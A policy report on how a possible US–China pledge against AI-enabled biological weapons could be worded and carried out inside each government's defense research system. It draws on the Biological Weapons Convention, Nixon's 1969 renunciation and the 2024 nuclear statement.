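# How a US–China pledge against AI-enabled biological weapons could change defense research in both countries

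## What the pledge would say and which programs it would have to reach

Biological weapons are germs or toxins that someone makes, keeps or releases to cause harm. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them but allows research for protective purposes. The United States and China both belong to the treaty, and both run biodefense programs, which study what an attacker could do and work on detectors, vaccines and treatments to protect people against a biological attack.

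Biologists use AI models to predict the shape of proteins, anticipate how viruses will change and search for drugs, but a prediction that helps one person improve a vaccine may help another get around it. In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on the risks of AI, which they had first held in 2024. One proposal for those talks is a joint statement in which the two governments promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. The pledge would not be legally binding, and inspectors could not easily check compliance. Any changes it made would come through the orders, budgets and reviews that determine which projects laboratories in each country's defense research system may run.

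### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced a pledge against AI-enabled biological weapons. They have only a series of agreements to keep talking and one spoken understanding about a different military use of AI.

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to open a new government-to-government dialogue on AI. Diplomats and experts from both countries had already met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but that session produced no significant results, according to Mint's January 2026 opinion article *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Former American officials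 told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that Washington could also use the talks to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is presumably a reason for Chinese officials to be careful about what they say there.

Officials held the first session of the new dialogue in September under the mechanism the two countries use for trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators do not run biodefense laboratories, so anything they agreed about biology would still have to reach the departments that do.

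Xi then came to Washington for a summit in the last week of September. The White House afterwards announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry did not adopt the American name for the technology, but said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Negotiators of a pledge would have to agree on what to call the technology before they settled any harder question.

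The incident channel would do little about weapons research, because a government hiding a weapons project would have no reason to use it. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to carry news of accidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into computer systems abroad or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, added that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to it.

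Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA pointed out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not of military decisions in particular. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

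Trump went further on November 20, when he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observed that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The phrase could cover a promise about biological weapons or almost any other commitment on AI.

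The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The agenda is already full, since the two leaders left a round of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for that meeting. It is also unclear whether both leaders want a pledge. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that in September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, and that two days later Xi called for joint work against its misuse. Trump's own talk of guardrails suggests that he distinguishes a short statement between two leaders from a global scheme.

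### What the Biological Weapons Convention already bans

Any pledge would supplement Article I of the BWC, in which members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery for using such agents in war or for other hostile purposes.

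Lawyers call the test in the first clause the general purpose criterion. The article lists no forbidden germs, so anyone applying the test has to look at which agent a laboratory holds, how much of it, and what for. A small sample of a dangerous pathogen is lawful if researchers need it to test a vaccine. A large stock of the same pathogen is very hard to justify that way, and even the small sample is unlawful if its holder wants it for a weapon.

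The drafters chose a purpose test because a list would have gone out of date. The ban covers agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, and member states have confirmed at review conferences that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to new scientific developments. An agent designed with an AI model is therefore subject to the same ban as one taken from soil.

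Still, the criterion is awkward to apply to AI work for two reasons. First, the article forbids states to "develop" weapons but does not mention research, and much of what an AI model does in biology looks like research because it is calculation that involves no germs. Second, an inspector can infer something about an owner's intentions from an enormous fermenter, but a file of predictions has no quantity in that sense, and a vaccine team's file may look just like a weapons team's. Because type and quantity help so little, the judgment depends almost entirely on the purpose of the work, which is the hardest of the three for an outsider to establish.

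Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) do not have to let anyone check for illegal stockpiles, according to UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018). At the time, the BWC had a handful of administrators, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a staff of about 500. Daniel Feakes, who led the BWC office, said that the convention was therefore much more about "what States do at a national level". A US–China pledge would also depend much more on what each country does at home than on outside checks.

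A hypothetical vaccine-forecast project shows why the pledge's wording matters. A defense laboratory, American or Chinese, wants to use an AI model to forecast how a known pathogen might come to evade existing vaccines, so that its researchers can prepare better ones before anyone needs them. This protective purpose makes the work lawful under the general purpose criterion. But the forecast would also describe how current vaccines fail, and a foreign intelligence service that heard of the project without knowing its purpose would have good reason to worry.

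With Pentagon support, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and their partners have already used machine learning and supercomputers to redesign a COVID-19 antibody after a new variant escaped the original. They published the redesigned antibody in 2024.

### Three ways to write the promise

The easiest text to agree on would restate the BWC and add a mention of AI. It might say, "The two countries reaffirm that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the use of artificial intelligence to develop biological weapons." Article I already forbids this, so a government that obeys the treaty would have no project to stop, and a government that secretly breaks it would be breaking the pledge too. The vaccine-forecast project would go ahead as planned because its purpose is protective.

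A restatement could still help by removing the doubt about whether the old ban covers work done only on a computer. If both leaders said plainly that designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing one, an official who reviews projects would have a firmer basis for stopping that work before it reached a laboratory. This would clarify the old ban, not create a new one. The text would have to be specific, though, and the one-sentence version above would not remove the doubt because it does not define "develop".

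A more demanding pledge would limit AI in threat assessment research, the part of biodefense that studies what an attacker could do. For example, it might say, "Neither country will use artificial intelligence to predict or design more harmful forms of pathogens, including for defensive purposes, except under agreed conditions." The BWC lets a state justify its work by a protective aim, but the words "including for defensive purposes" would remove that justification for one class of projects. The pledge would therefore cover work that is now done openly and lawfully, including the vaccine-forecast project. Whether that project survived would depend on the agreed conditions, which might require approval from a more senior official, require notice to the other government that such work exists, or rule the project out.

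The case for a research limit starts from the difficulty of telling whether another country's threat assessment is defensive. American officials know, or believe they know, that their own studies of attack are defensive, but they cannot know this about Chinese studies. Chinese officials are in the same position. Each side may then expand its studies to keep up with what it suspects the other of doing. That would leave more people studying, and more files describing, how a pathogen could do worse damage, although neither government set out to build a weapon.

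However, a country that gave up AI forecasts would have to wait for a changed pathogen to appear before it started on a vaccine, while terrorists and states outside the pledge would face no such restriction. The forecasts to be banned would also be hard to define. Civilian scientists forecast the evolution of influenza every year to choose the strains for the next vaccine, and nobody wants them to stop. A rule would have to separate their work from military work on similar questions, which may differ more in who funds it and who reads the results than in the science.

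Much of the disagreement is about whether a given forecast would help vaccine makers more than people trying to build weapons. If it mostly helps vaccine makers, a limit would lead to more deaths, but a limit starts to look sensible if the vaccines would take years and the forecast could leak quickly. The balance probably differs from project to project, which favors conditions and case-by-case approval over a flat ban. That approach would also make the pledge easier to weaken, since each government would decide its own cases.

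The mildest pledge would target only terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, without restricting the two states' own research. It could read, "The two countries will work together to prevent non-state actors from using artificial intelligence to acquire biological weapons." Most of the burden would fall on AI companies, firms that make DNA to order, and civilian laboratories. A defense laboratory might have to guard its models and data better. The vaccine-forecast project would continue and might even benefit, since its managers could ask for more money by presenting it as preparation against terrorism.

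Officials have also come closest to endorsing this version. Bessent's "protocol" of May concerned non-state actors. After the September summit, he said that future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The January opinion article in Mint likewise listed novel bioweapons among the threats that terrorist groups could pose to both countries.

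In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued a fuller text, the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). It grew out of Track II talks, unofficial meetings where experts from the two countries can speak more freely than diplomats. NTI and CACDA called for technical guardrails on AI in the life sciences, joint international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. They named the misuse of biology by non-state actors as the problem to solve, and did not ask either government to limit its own military research.

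Two items in the statement by NTI and CACDA could nonetheless apply to state programs. The first is a call for experts from both sides to draft standards, which governments could then consult, for overseeing dual-use research (research with both peaceful and harmful uses). The second concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. NTI and CACDA reaffirmed their shared view that such organisms "should never be created", with no exception for a good purpose or a responsible laboratory, which is how a research limit would work. This seems to have been easy to accept because no army has mirror organisms and few scientists want them. Threat assessment would be harder to limit because governments already do it and think they need it.

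On present evidence, a pledge signed soon would most likely target non-state actors or restate the treaty. Neither version would require defense laboratories to stop any lawful work. Of the three, only the research limit would, and no official on either side has publicly proposed it.

### The programs on each side

American biodefense has no single owner. Six programs or groups of laboratories matter most for a pledge, and they sit in three departments.

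| Program | What it does | What a research limit would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and Biological Defense Program (Pentagon) | Pays for detectors, protective equipment, vaccines and treatments for the armed forces | Research plans and budgets across the military |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DARPA (Pentagon) | Funds high-risk research, mostly at universities and companies | Contracts for predictive work; around 2010 DARPA began a program to forecast how viruses evolve |
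| Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Pentagon) | Manages much of the science funding for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program; helps partner countries secure pathogens and track outbreaks | Choice of research projects; data from laboratories abroad |
| Army laboratories (Pentagon) | Study dangerous pathogens and test vaccines at Fort Detrick, Maryland; develop detection and protection at Aberdeen, Maryland | Experiments that follow up an AI forecast |
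| National laboratories (Energy Department) | Combine biology with some of the world's fastest supercomputers, often with Pentagon money | The modeling itself |
| National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (Homeland Security) | Characterizes biological threats and analyzes evidence from suspected attacks | Its main line of work |

Money and work routinely cross departmental lines. The vaccine-forecast project could easily have a Pentagon sponsor, an Energy Department laboratory to run the model and an Army laboratory to test the resulting vaccine. An order that bound only the Pentagon would cover the sponsor and the Army laboratory. It would not cover the Energy Department's own spending on similar modeling, or any of the Homeland Security center's work, although threat assessment is more central to that center's mission than to that of any other body in the table. The Pentagon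 is the largest of the three departments, but a limit that applied only to it could easily be avoided by funding the research through the other two.

In China, the pledge would have to reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), especially the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), its main institute for medical and biological defense research.

### What each government accuses the other of

Negotiators would start with existing American concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In its 2024 annual report on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements, the State Department wrote that Chinese biological activities raised concerns about compliance with Article I. It pointed to research at Chinese military medical institutions, including work on toxins, that could serve peaceful or hostile ends. The department also assessed that China had run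 an offensive program in earlier decades, and said it could not tell whether China had eliminated that program, as Article II requires.

That report states outright that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, but on China it describes only concerns and missing information. This much weaker charge rests largely on the dual-use nature of the research, so the report could probably have cited the vaccine-forecast project at a Chinese military laboratory as evidence.

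The Chinese government says that it has always met its obligations under the treaty, and it makes accusations of its own. In March 2022 a foreign ministry spokesman claimed that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and he demanded an account of the work at Fort Detrick. Chinese officials also often point out that the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001 that would have added inspections to the BWC. American officials answer that the laboratories abroad belong to the partner countries, which use them to detect outbreaks and store dangerous samples safely, and that American biodefense is lawful. In November 2022 China was the only country to join Russia in voting for a UN Security Council investigation of Russia's claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine.

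The American charges are more specific than the Chinese ones. They concern a recognizable kind of research at named kinds of institutions, though the public version of the report gives readers little with which to test them. A count of laboratories that received American money does not show that anyone in them worked on weapons, and China has not published evidence that anyone did. Each government maintains that it already does what a restatement would require, so each could sign one without changing any projects, then cite it the next time it accused the other. Talks on a research limit would raise the accusations at once. American negotiators would want to know what the limit meant for AMMS, Chinese negotiators would ask about Fort Detrick and the laboratories abroad, and each side would have to describe defensive work that it has so far preferred not to disclose. A promise about terrorists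 avoids these questions, which may be one reason officials keep returning to it.

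## How a leaders' statement becomes an internal order

A joint statement by Trump and Xi on AI and biological weapons would not immediately require anyone in a laboratory to work differently. Government scientists follow department rules, approved project plans and contracts, which stay in force until an official with the right authority changes them, and a joint statement does not order any official to do so.

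A treaty has more legal force than a pledge. It becomes part of American federal law once the Senate consents and the president ratifies it, and Congress can add penalties, as it did for the BWC in 1990 by making it a federal crime to develop a biological weapon. A scientist who ignored the pledge but complied with the BWC would break no law, though he could still be disciplined for disobeying a superior.

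### The American chain of orders

The research limit would ban using AI to predict "more harmful forms" of pathogens except under agreed conditions. If the two leaders agreed to it, officials would have to write or amend several documents before any scientist on the vaccine-forecast project, which spans the Pentagon and the Energy Department, had to change their work.

The United States would need to begin with an implementing directive, the internal order that turns a leader's statement into duties for named offices. When the president issues such an order, the current administration calls it a National Security Presidential Memorandum. Staff at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, would write the draft and send it to the departments. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security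 and the intelligence agencies could object, and their disputes would go up to deputy secretaries, then cabinet secretaries, then the president. The directive is the best place to define "predict" and "more harmful", because only the president can bind all three departments that have biodefense laboratories. If the NSC staff wrote nothing, each department could decide that its existing policy satisfied the pledge.

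Each department would then write its own rules. At the Pentagon, the office in charge of a subject drafts a directive, and the military services, the Joint Staff and the department's lawyers comment on it. An office that refuses to agree can hold it up until someone more senior overrules the objection, so a directive can easily take a year. The secretary could move faster by signing a short memorandum, but a successor could let that lapse more easily than a directive. If the Pentagon did neither, its laboratories would continue to work under existing directives.

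Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore. The department usually attaches a separate list of contractor requirements to an order, and the list binds a laboratory only when the department adds it to the laboratory's contract. The laboratory's managers can object to the draft order, and again before the department changes the contract. Without that change, the order would bind the department's civil servants but not the contractor employees who run the supercomputer. Homeland Security would need a separate order for its biodefense center, which a contractor also runs.

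A department's directive usually sets out principles and responsibilities, leaving lower-level staff to decide which projects it covers. For the Pentagon's share of the vaccine-forecast project, staff at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and at the Army command above the test laboratory would probably decide. They might draft an instruction requiring a named official's approval for any AI forecast of how a pathogen escapes vaccines. Program managers and scientists, who would know more about the work than anyone above them, could object that the rule would stop useful research. Without an instruction, a program manager would have to guess what "more harmful forms" meant for her own project.

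Finally, a contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign for the government, would have to amend the project's terms, including the agreement that sends Pentagon money to the Energy Department laboratory. The laboratory could ask for more time or money in return. Until the terms changed, the scientists could keep producing the forecast the government had ordered.

The pledge could have no effect, even if nobody defied the president, because an official was busy with other work and never wrote the instruction to carry it out. Outside observers would be unable to tell a project that continued for this reason from one that had passed a careful review.

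### Why officials might comply anyway

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor who had been the State Department's chief lawyer under President Kennedy, was more hopeful about what happens inside a government. Debates about arms control at the time focused on whether one country could catch another cheating. In *An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements* (1972), Chayes examined how a large government would cheat and concluded that doing so would be difficult even if nobody abroad was watching.

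He argues that while diplomats negotiate a treaty, every affected agency reviews it, and the president bargains with the agencies that could block it, above all the military. By the time the Senate votes, generals and cabinet members have testified that the treaty serves the national interest. The policy is then settled, and officials apply it as a matter of course. Budget officers refuse money for banned work. Ambitious officers and engineers move to fields with better prospects, which leaves fewer people to argue for the banned program. An agency now complies by default, which is easy for a large organization. Anyone who wants to violate the treaty has to reopen the decision, win over many of the same agencies and trust them all to keep the secret.

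A political pledge would be weaker than a treaty at almost every step. Two leaders can agree on a sentence in an afternoon, and the public learned of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI from a television interview, so the agencies might have had no part in the pledge. Officials who did not help negotiate it would not have committed themselves to it. No general would have had to defend it before the Senate, and lawyers would have no treaty text to apply.

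Budget control also works only if officials can recognize the banned work. A missile defense site needs land, concrete and its own budget line. An AI forecast may need only a few salaries and some computer time, paid for out of a larger vaccine project, so a budget officer trying to enforce the pledge might find no separate item to cut.

The career argument has a similar problem. A scientist whose field disappears under a ratified treaty has good reason to retrain, but under a presidential pledge she may decide to wait, knowing that Trump's term ends in January 2029. She may not need to retrain anyway, since forbidden and permitted forecasts require the same skills.

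The part of the argument about routine holds up best. If the president and the departments issued written orders, most officials would follow them without asking whether there was a treaty behind them. Chayes's mechanism could therefore work for a pledge, but it would start with the internal order rather than the leaders' statement. Soviet officials had budgets, careers and routines too, but their orders were to build weapons. After the Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972, its leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people.

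Other writers expect agencies to bend even a clear order. Morton Halperin, who worked on the NSC staff in 1969, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that officials tend to see the national interest through the interests of their own organization, and that they have many ways to delay or reshape a presidential decision they dislike. Officials can do this in good faith. Someone who has spent twenty years on vaccines will think a vaccine forecast is defensive and read the pledge accordingly.

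The history of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty supports both Halperin and Chayes. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based missile defenses, which earlier administrations had thought were banned. Senators went back to the ratification record and argued that the Senate had consented to the stricter reading, and Congress then limited funding to tests that complied with it. Officials reinterpreted the promise to protect a program, as Halperin would expect, but the formal process that Chayes thought important gave their opponents a way to resist. Opponents of a similar reinterpretation of the pledge would have no ratification record to cite.

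### How Nixon's renunciation reached the laboratories

Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons is the best American case for testing these ideas. Officials began carrying it out when it was only a president's policy, because the BWC did not open for signature until 1972 and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Many of the internal papers are now public, and Wampler (2001) collected the main ones in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

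The process began on April 30, 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow. On May 28 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered an interagency study in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). According to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Pentagon's contribution was late and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October 5. At the end of October a group of senior officials asked for seven changes to the draft, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research.

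The finished study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the NSC on November 10. By then Laird favored keeping only a defensive program, and State Department staff advised their secretary to support him. Laird's agreement made the decision much easier to carry out, because he was in charge of the weapons.

On November 25, the day Nixon announced the renunciation, Kissinger sent the departments an order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, which gave most of the work to named officials. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the weapons, with no deadline, the head of the CIA was to keep watching other countries' programs, and a committee of under secretaries was to review the American program every year. Kissinger confined the program to defensive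 research, but added that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists needed to understand in order to plan defenses.

This exception rested on an argument that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had made to Franklin Roosevelt in 1942: "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense" (quoted in US Army, 2009, a history of the program that the Army completed in 1977). Most threat assessment research today depends on the same reasoning, as would the vaccine-forecast project.

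#### The dispute over toxins

The agencies soon found that the order did not settle whether toxins were biological weapons, which Nixon had given up, or chemical weapons, which he had kept for retaliation. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but they do not multiply as germs do, and officials disagreed about how to classify them. The answer would decide whether the United States kept its toxin stockpile. In December Michael Guhin of the NSC staff told Kissinger that the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin meant to incapacitate people, according to Wampler's summary of his memorandum. Kissinger ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85* and asked for the report by January 16, 1970.

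The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of developing and stockpiling toxins, whether made biologically or by chemical synthesis. Laird's office favored research into synthetic toxins, although the country could not yet make them. In *Revised Paper, dated 4 February 1970, on Toxins*, DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, also wanted to keep the synthetic option. He thought this would answer most critics, because the military would clearly no longer need its biological production plant. In *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, Smith, who ran the arms control agency, recommended giving up all toxins, however they were made, because the military case for them was unpersuasive and keeping them would do serious political damage.

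Nixon chose the course Smith recommended and announced it on February 14, 1970. On February 20, Kissinger issued the order, NSDM 44, which confined military work on toxins to defensive research.

The renunciation illustrates Halperin's argument well, because within weeks officials had a plausible reading of it that would have saved a class of weapons. That reading failed, probably because the president still cared how his renunciation looked. The New York Times had also reported on the disagreement, which made it harder to settle quietly. An AI pledge could easily leave it similarly unclear whether designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing one. Someone would have to notice the ambiguity and then get a president to spend time on the pledge again.

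#### Stocks, budgets and buildings

Disposal went more slowly, and by the middle of 1970 Laird had still not sent his recommendations. Guhin reported in *Request for Defense's Recommendations re Destruction of Biological Weapons* that Laird had two rival proposals for the biological laboratories at Fort Detrick. The Army and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them at half capacity. Two offices on Laird's own staff wanted to give them to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and move the defensive program elsewhere. Kissinger decided that the matter did not need the president and wrote on the memorandum, "Give Laird 2 weeks in memo."

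The deadline seems to have worked. On July 6 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, including 220 pounds of anthrax. He also proposed to give up the Detrick laboratories and the production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million.

Four months later, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) described what was happening to the money.

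| Biological and toxin program, $ million | Fiscal 1970 | Fiscal 1971 | Fiscal 1972 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive research | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpiles and production plant | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| General investigations, including threat studies | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Defense against biological agents | 4.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Defensive equipment | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Total, including testing | 24.9 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

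Funding for offensive research, stockpiles and production ended within a year, as one would expect from Chayes's argument. But spending on defense against biological agents rose by more than half, and the Army's proposal for 1972 was still far above Laird's $10 million. The general investigations budget, which covered work on how an enemy might produce and spread biological agents, hardly changed. That budget matters most to anyone hoping for a research limit on AI, because Nixon's order expressly allowed this kind of threat assessment.

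Officials budgeted another $11.5 million to destroy the stocks, but by November 1970 they had not started, partly because a new law required them to assess the environmental effects first. They expected the work to take between three months and a year at each of four sites. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that people might see further delay as "foot dragging" or as a plan to secretly keep some of the agents. Workers began destroying the stocks at Pine Bluff in May 1971 and destroyed the last of them elsewhere in early 1973, although the CIA kept a small amount of toxin that it should have given up.

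The annual review also showed that the word "defensive" was still vague. The reviewers' superiors recommended a new committee to define the research program more precisely and decide which parts should be secret. Hartman then used *National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee Decision Memorandum 58A* to pass on Nixon's request for a report on the remaining defensive programs by August 15, 1971, nearly two years after the renunciation.

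The buildings were transferred last. The White House announced in January 1971 that Pine Bluff's biological facilities would become a center for toxicology research, and on October 19 Nixon went to Fort Detrick to announce that its laboratories would switch to cancer research. According to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*, the cancer center opened on June 26, 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 within three months. By comparison, the biological weapons program had employed 3,900 people at four sites at its wartime peak. The Army's medical institute stayed at Detrick and continued its defensive work.

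The conversion probably did more to make the decision last than one would expect from its small staff, because a civilian agency now had its own people and plans in the buildings. A later president who wanted to make the weapons again would have had to find another site.

### Which parts of that record an AI pledge could repeat

Like Nixon's renunciation, an AI pledge would begin as a policy without inspectors, and it would probably leave room for defensive research. The White House could also copy Nixon's staff, who spent six months on a review before the announcement, assigned most tasks to named officials, and required a report every year. The White House could improve on NSDM 35 by setting deadlines from the start, since Laird sent his plan only after Kissinger gave him one.

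Other parts of Nixon's decision would be harder to copy. He closed a program that the United States acknowledged, with a factory and stocks that officials could weigh. Neither government admits to having an AI-enabled biological weapons program, so neither has one it could publicly close. A model that predicts how proteins behave also has medical uses, and cancer researchers may already be using it, so neither government would destroy it or give it to them as a sign of good faith.

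The Pentagon in 1969 was also willing to give up biological weapons. Scientists advising the White House had recommended this, and outside critics such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the weapons were dangerous to keep and of little military use. Officials who run threat assessment today believe that soldiers and civilians would be less safe without it, so they would fight a research limit much harder than Laird fought to keep anthrax weapons.

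Nixon also acted alone. Because his decision did not depend on Soviet behavior, his officials could not put off destroying the stocks until the Soviet Union did the same. Under a joint pledge, any reluctant US office could say it was waiting for proof that China had complied. A joint pledge would also give each government standing to complain if the other broke it, which Nixon's decision gave no one. But a complaint would have little effect if neither side could see what the other was doing.

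### What the 2024 nuclear statement changed

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This case is closer in form to the proposed pledge, since both are short, non-binding promises by the United States and China about AI and a weapon of mass destruction.

The United States had already adopted the same position several times:

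- In mid-2022 the United States, Britain and France told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.
- In October 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.
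- In February 2023 the State Department put a similar commitment into a proposed international declaration on military AI, though the version that other governments joined that November omitted it.
- In October 2024, less than a month before Lima, the Biden administration issued rules for AI in national security agencies that forbade them to remove the human from those actions.

The Lima meeting therefore did not change American officers' instructions. The following month, Congress declared in the annual defense policy law, which Biden signed on December 23, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both parties had proposed a stricter rule in April 2023, long before the two leaders met, so the idea did not come from Lima. That proposal would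 have banned funding for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, whereas the provision that passed is a statement of policy.

No internal Chinese order to carry out the statement is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because China publishes very little about how it commands its nuclear forces. Xi may have given an order in secret, or Chinese officers may already have worked under a similar rule. But China's public position clearly changed. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made, and six months later Xi joined Biden in a version of it.

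The two governments probably agreed easily on the Lima sentence because neither had to stop anything it was known to be doing. A pledge that restated the BWC would be similar, and American officials could carry it out by citing existing rules. A limit on research would be harder to agree on, but its effects would be much easier to trace. If the Pentagon and the Energy Department restricted AI vaccine forecasts soon after a summit, the pledge would be the obvious explanation.

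## Funding guidance and grant conditions in the United States

The most direct way to restrict AI vaccine forecasts would be to stop paying for them. Federal agencies fund most American biodefense research, and they can attach conditions to that funding without a new law. How soon a condition changed research would depend on when in the budget cycle officials added it.

### From planning guidance to an award

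Suppose Trump and Xi agreed to the research limit in Miami in December 2026. The Pentagon's budget cycle starts with planning guidance, in which the defense secretary tells the military services and agencies what to prepare for. The Pentagon plans about two years ahead, so new guidance in early 2027 would shape the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.

In the summer of 2027 the services and agencies would respond with program proposals, which set out what they want to fund over the next five years. Managers of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program could leave AI forecasts out of their proposals, or keep them and call them vaccine development.

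The Pentagon would send its budget request to Congress in early 2028, and the documents justifying each line could easily mention the pledge. The Pentagon already cites the BWC in describing a $2.4 million line for technology to destroy chemical and biological weapons, according to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Elimination Technology Improvement*. But such a mention explains the purpose of one project and doesn't affect any other.

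Congress then passes two acts, each of which takes most of a year. The authorization act sets defense policy and usually passes in December, while the appropriations act provides the money. By August 2026, three of the four responsible committees had marked up their plans for fiscal 2027, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft appropriations act, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

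A late appropriations bill would help supporters of a pledge, because members of Congress could add a ban that would take effect when the president signed the bill. If Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding, existing projects would mostly carry on under their old terms. In fiscal 2025, the military operated under a continuing resolution for the entire year for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

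After Congress provides money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has to release it. In June 2026, OMB approved a release for the Pentagon's defense-wide research account, covering money the department can use over two fiscal years (OMB, 2026). OMB can attach conditions to a release, so it could hold back some funds until the Pentagon explained how it would carry out the pledge. Adding such a condition would take only weeks, but OMB cannot lawfully withhold money just because the president dislikes what Congress funded.

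Program managers publish solicitations inviting proposals, then award funding. A clause in a solicitation would reach scientists while they were still designing their projects and might change new work within six months to a year. A clause in a new award would apply from the day both parties signed. For a contract already in progress, the contracting officer could order an immediate stop to the work and negotiate the new terms later.

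A president who wanted quick results would therefore start with awards, and use planning guidance to keep the work from returning in later budgets. The president might not need Congress's approval to move the money. Under the threshold the Senate Appropriations Committee published for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has to seek approval to shift more than $15 million in research funds. An AI forecast could easily cost less than that, so managers could cancel one, or quietly pay for it from another program, without asking Congress.

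### How little the budget shows about AI

For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $36.6 million for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program's basic research, according to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, which republishes budget data. It also lists $247.0 million for advanced technology development, $272.9 million for prototypes, $79.1 million for systems already in use and $67.3 million for management support. These figures exclude applied research and equipment purchases.

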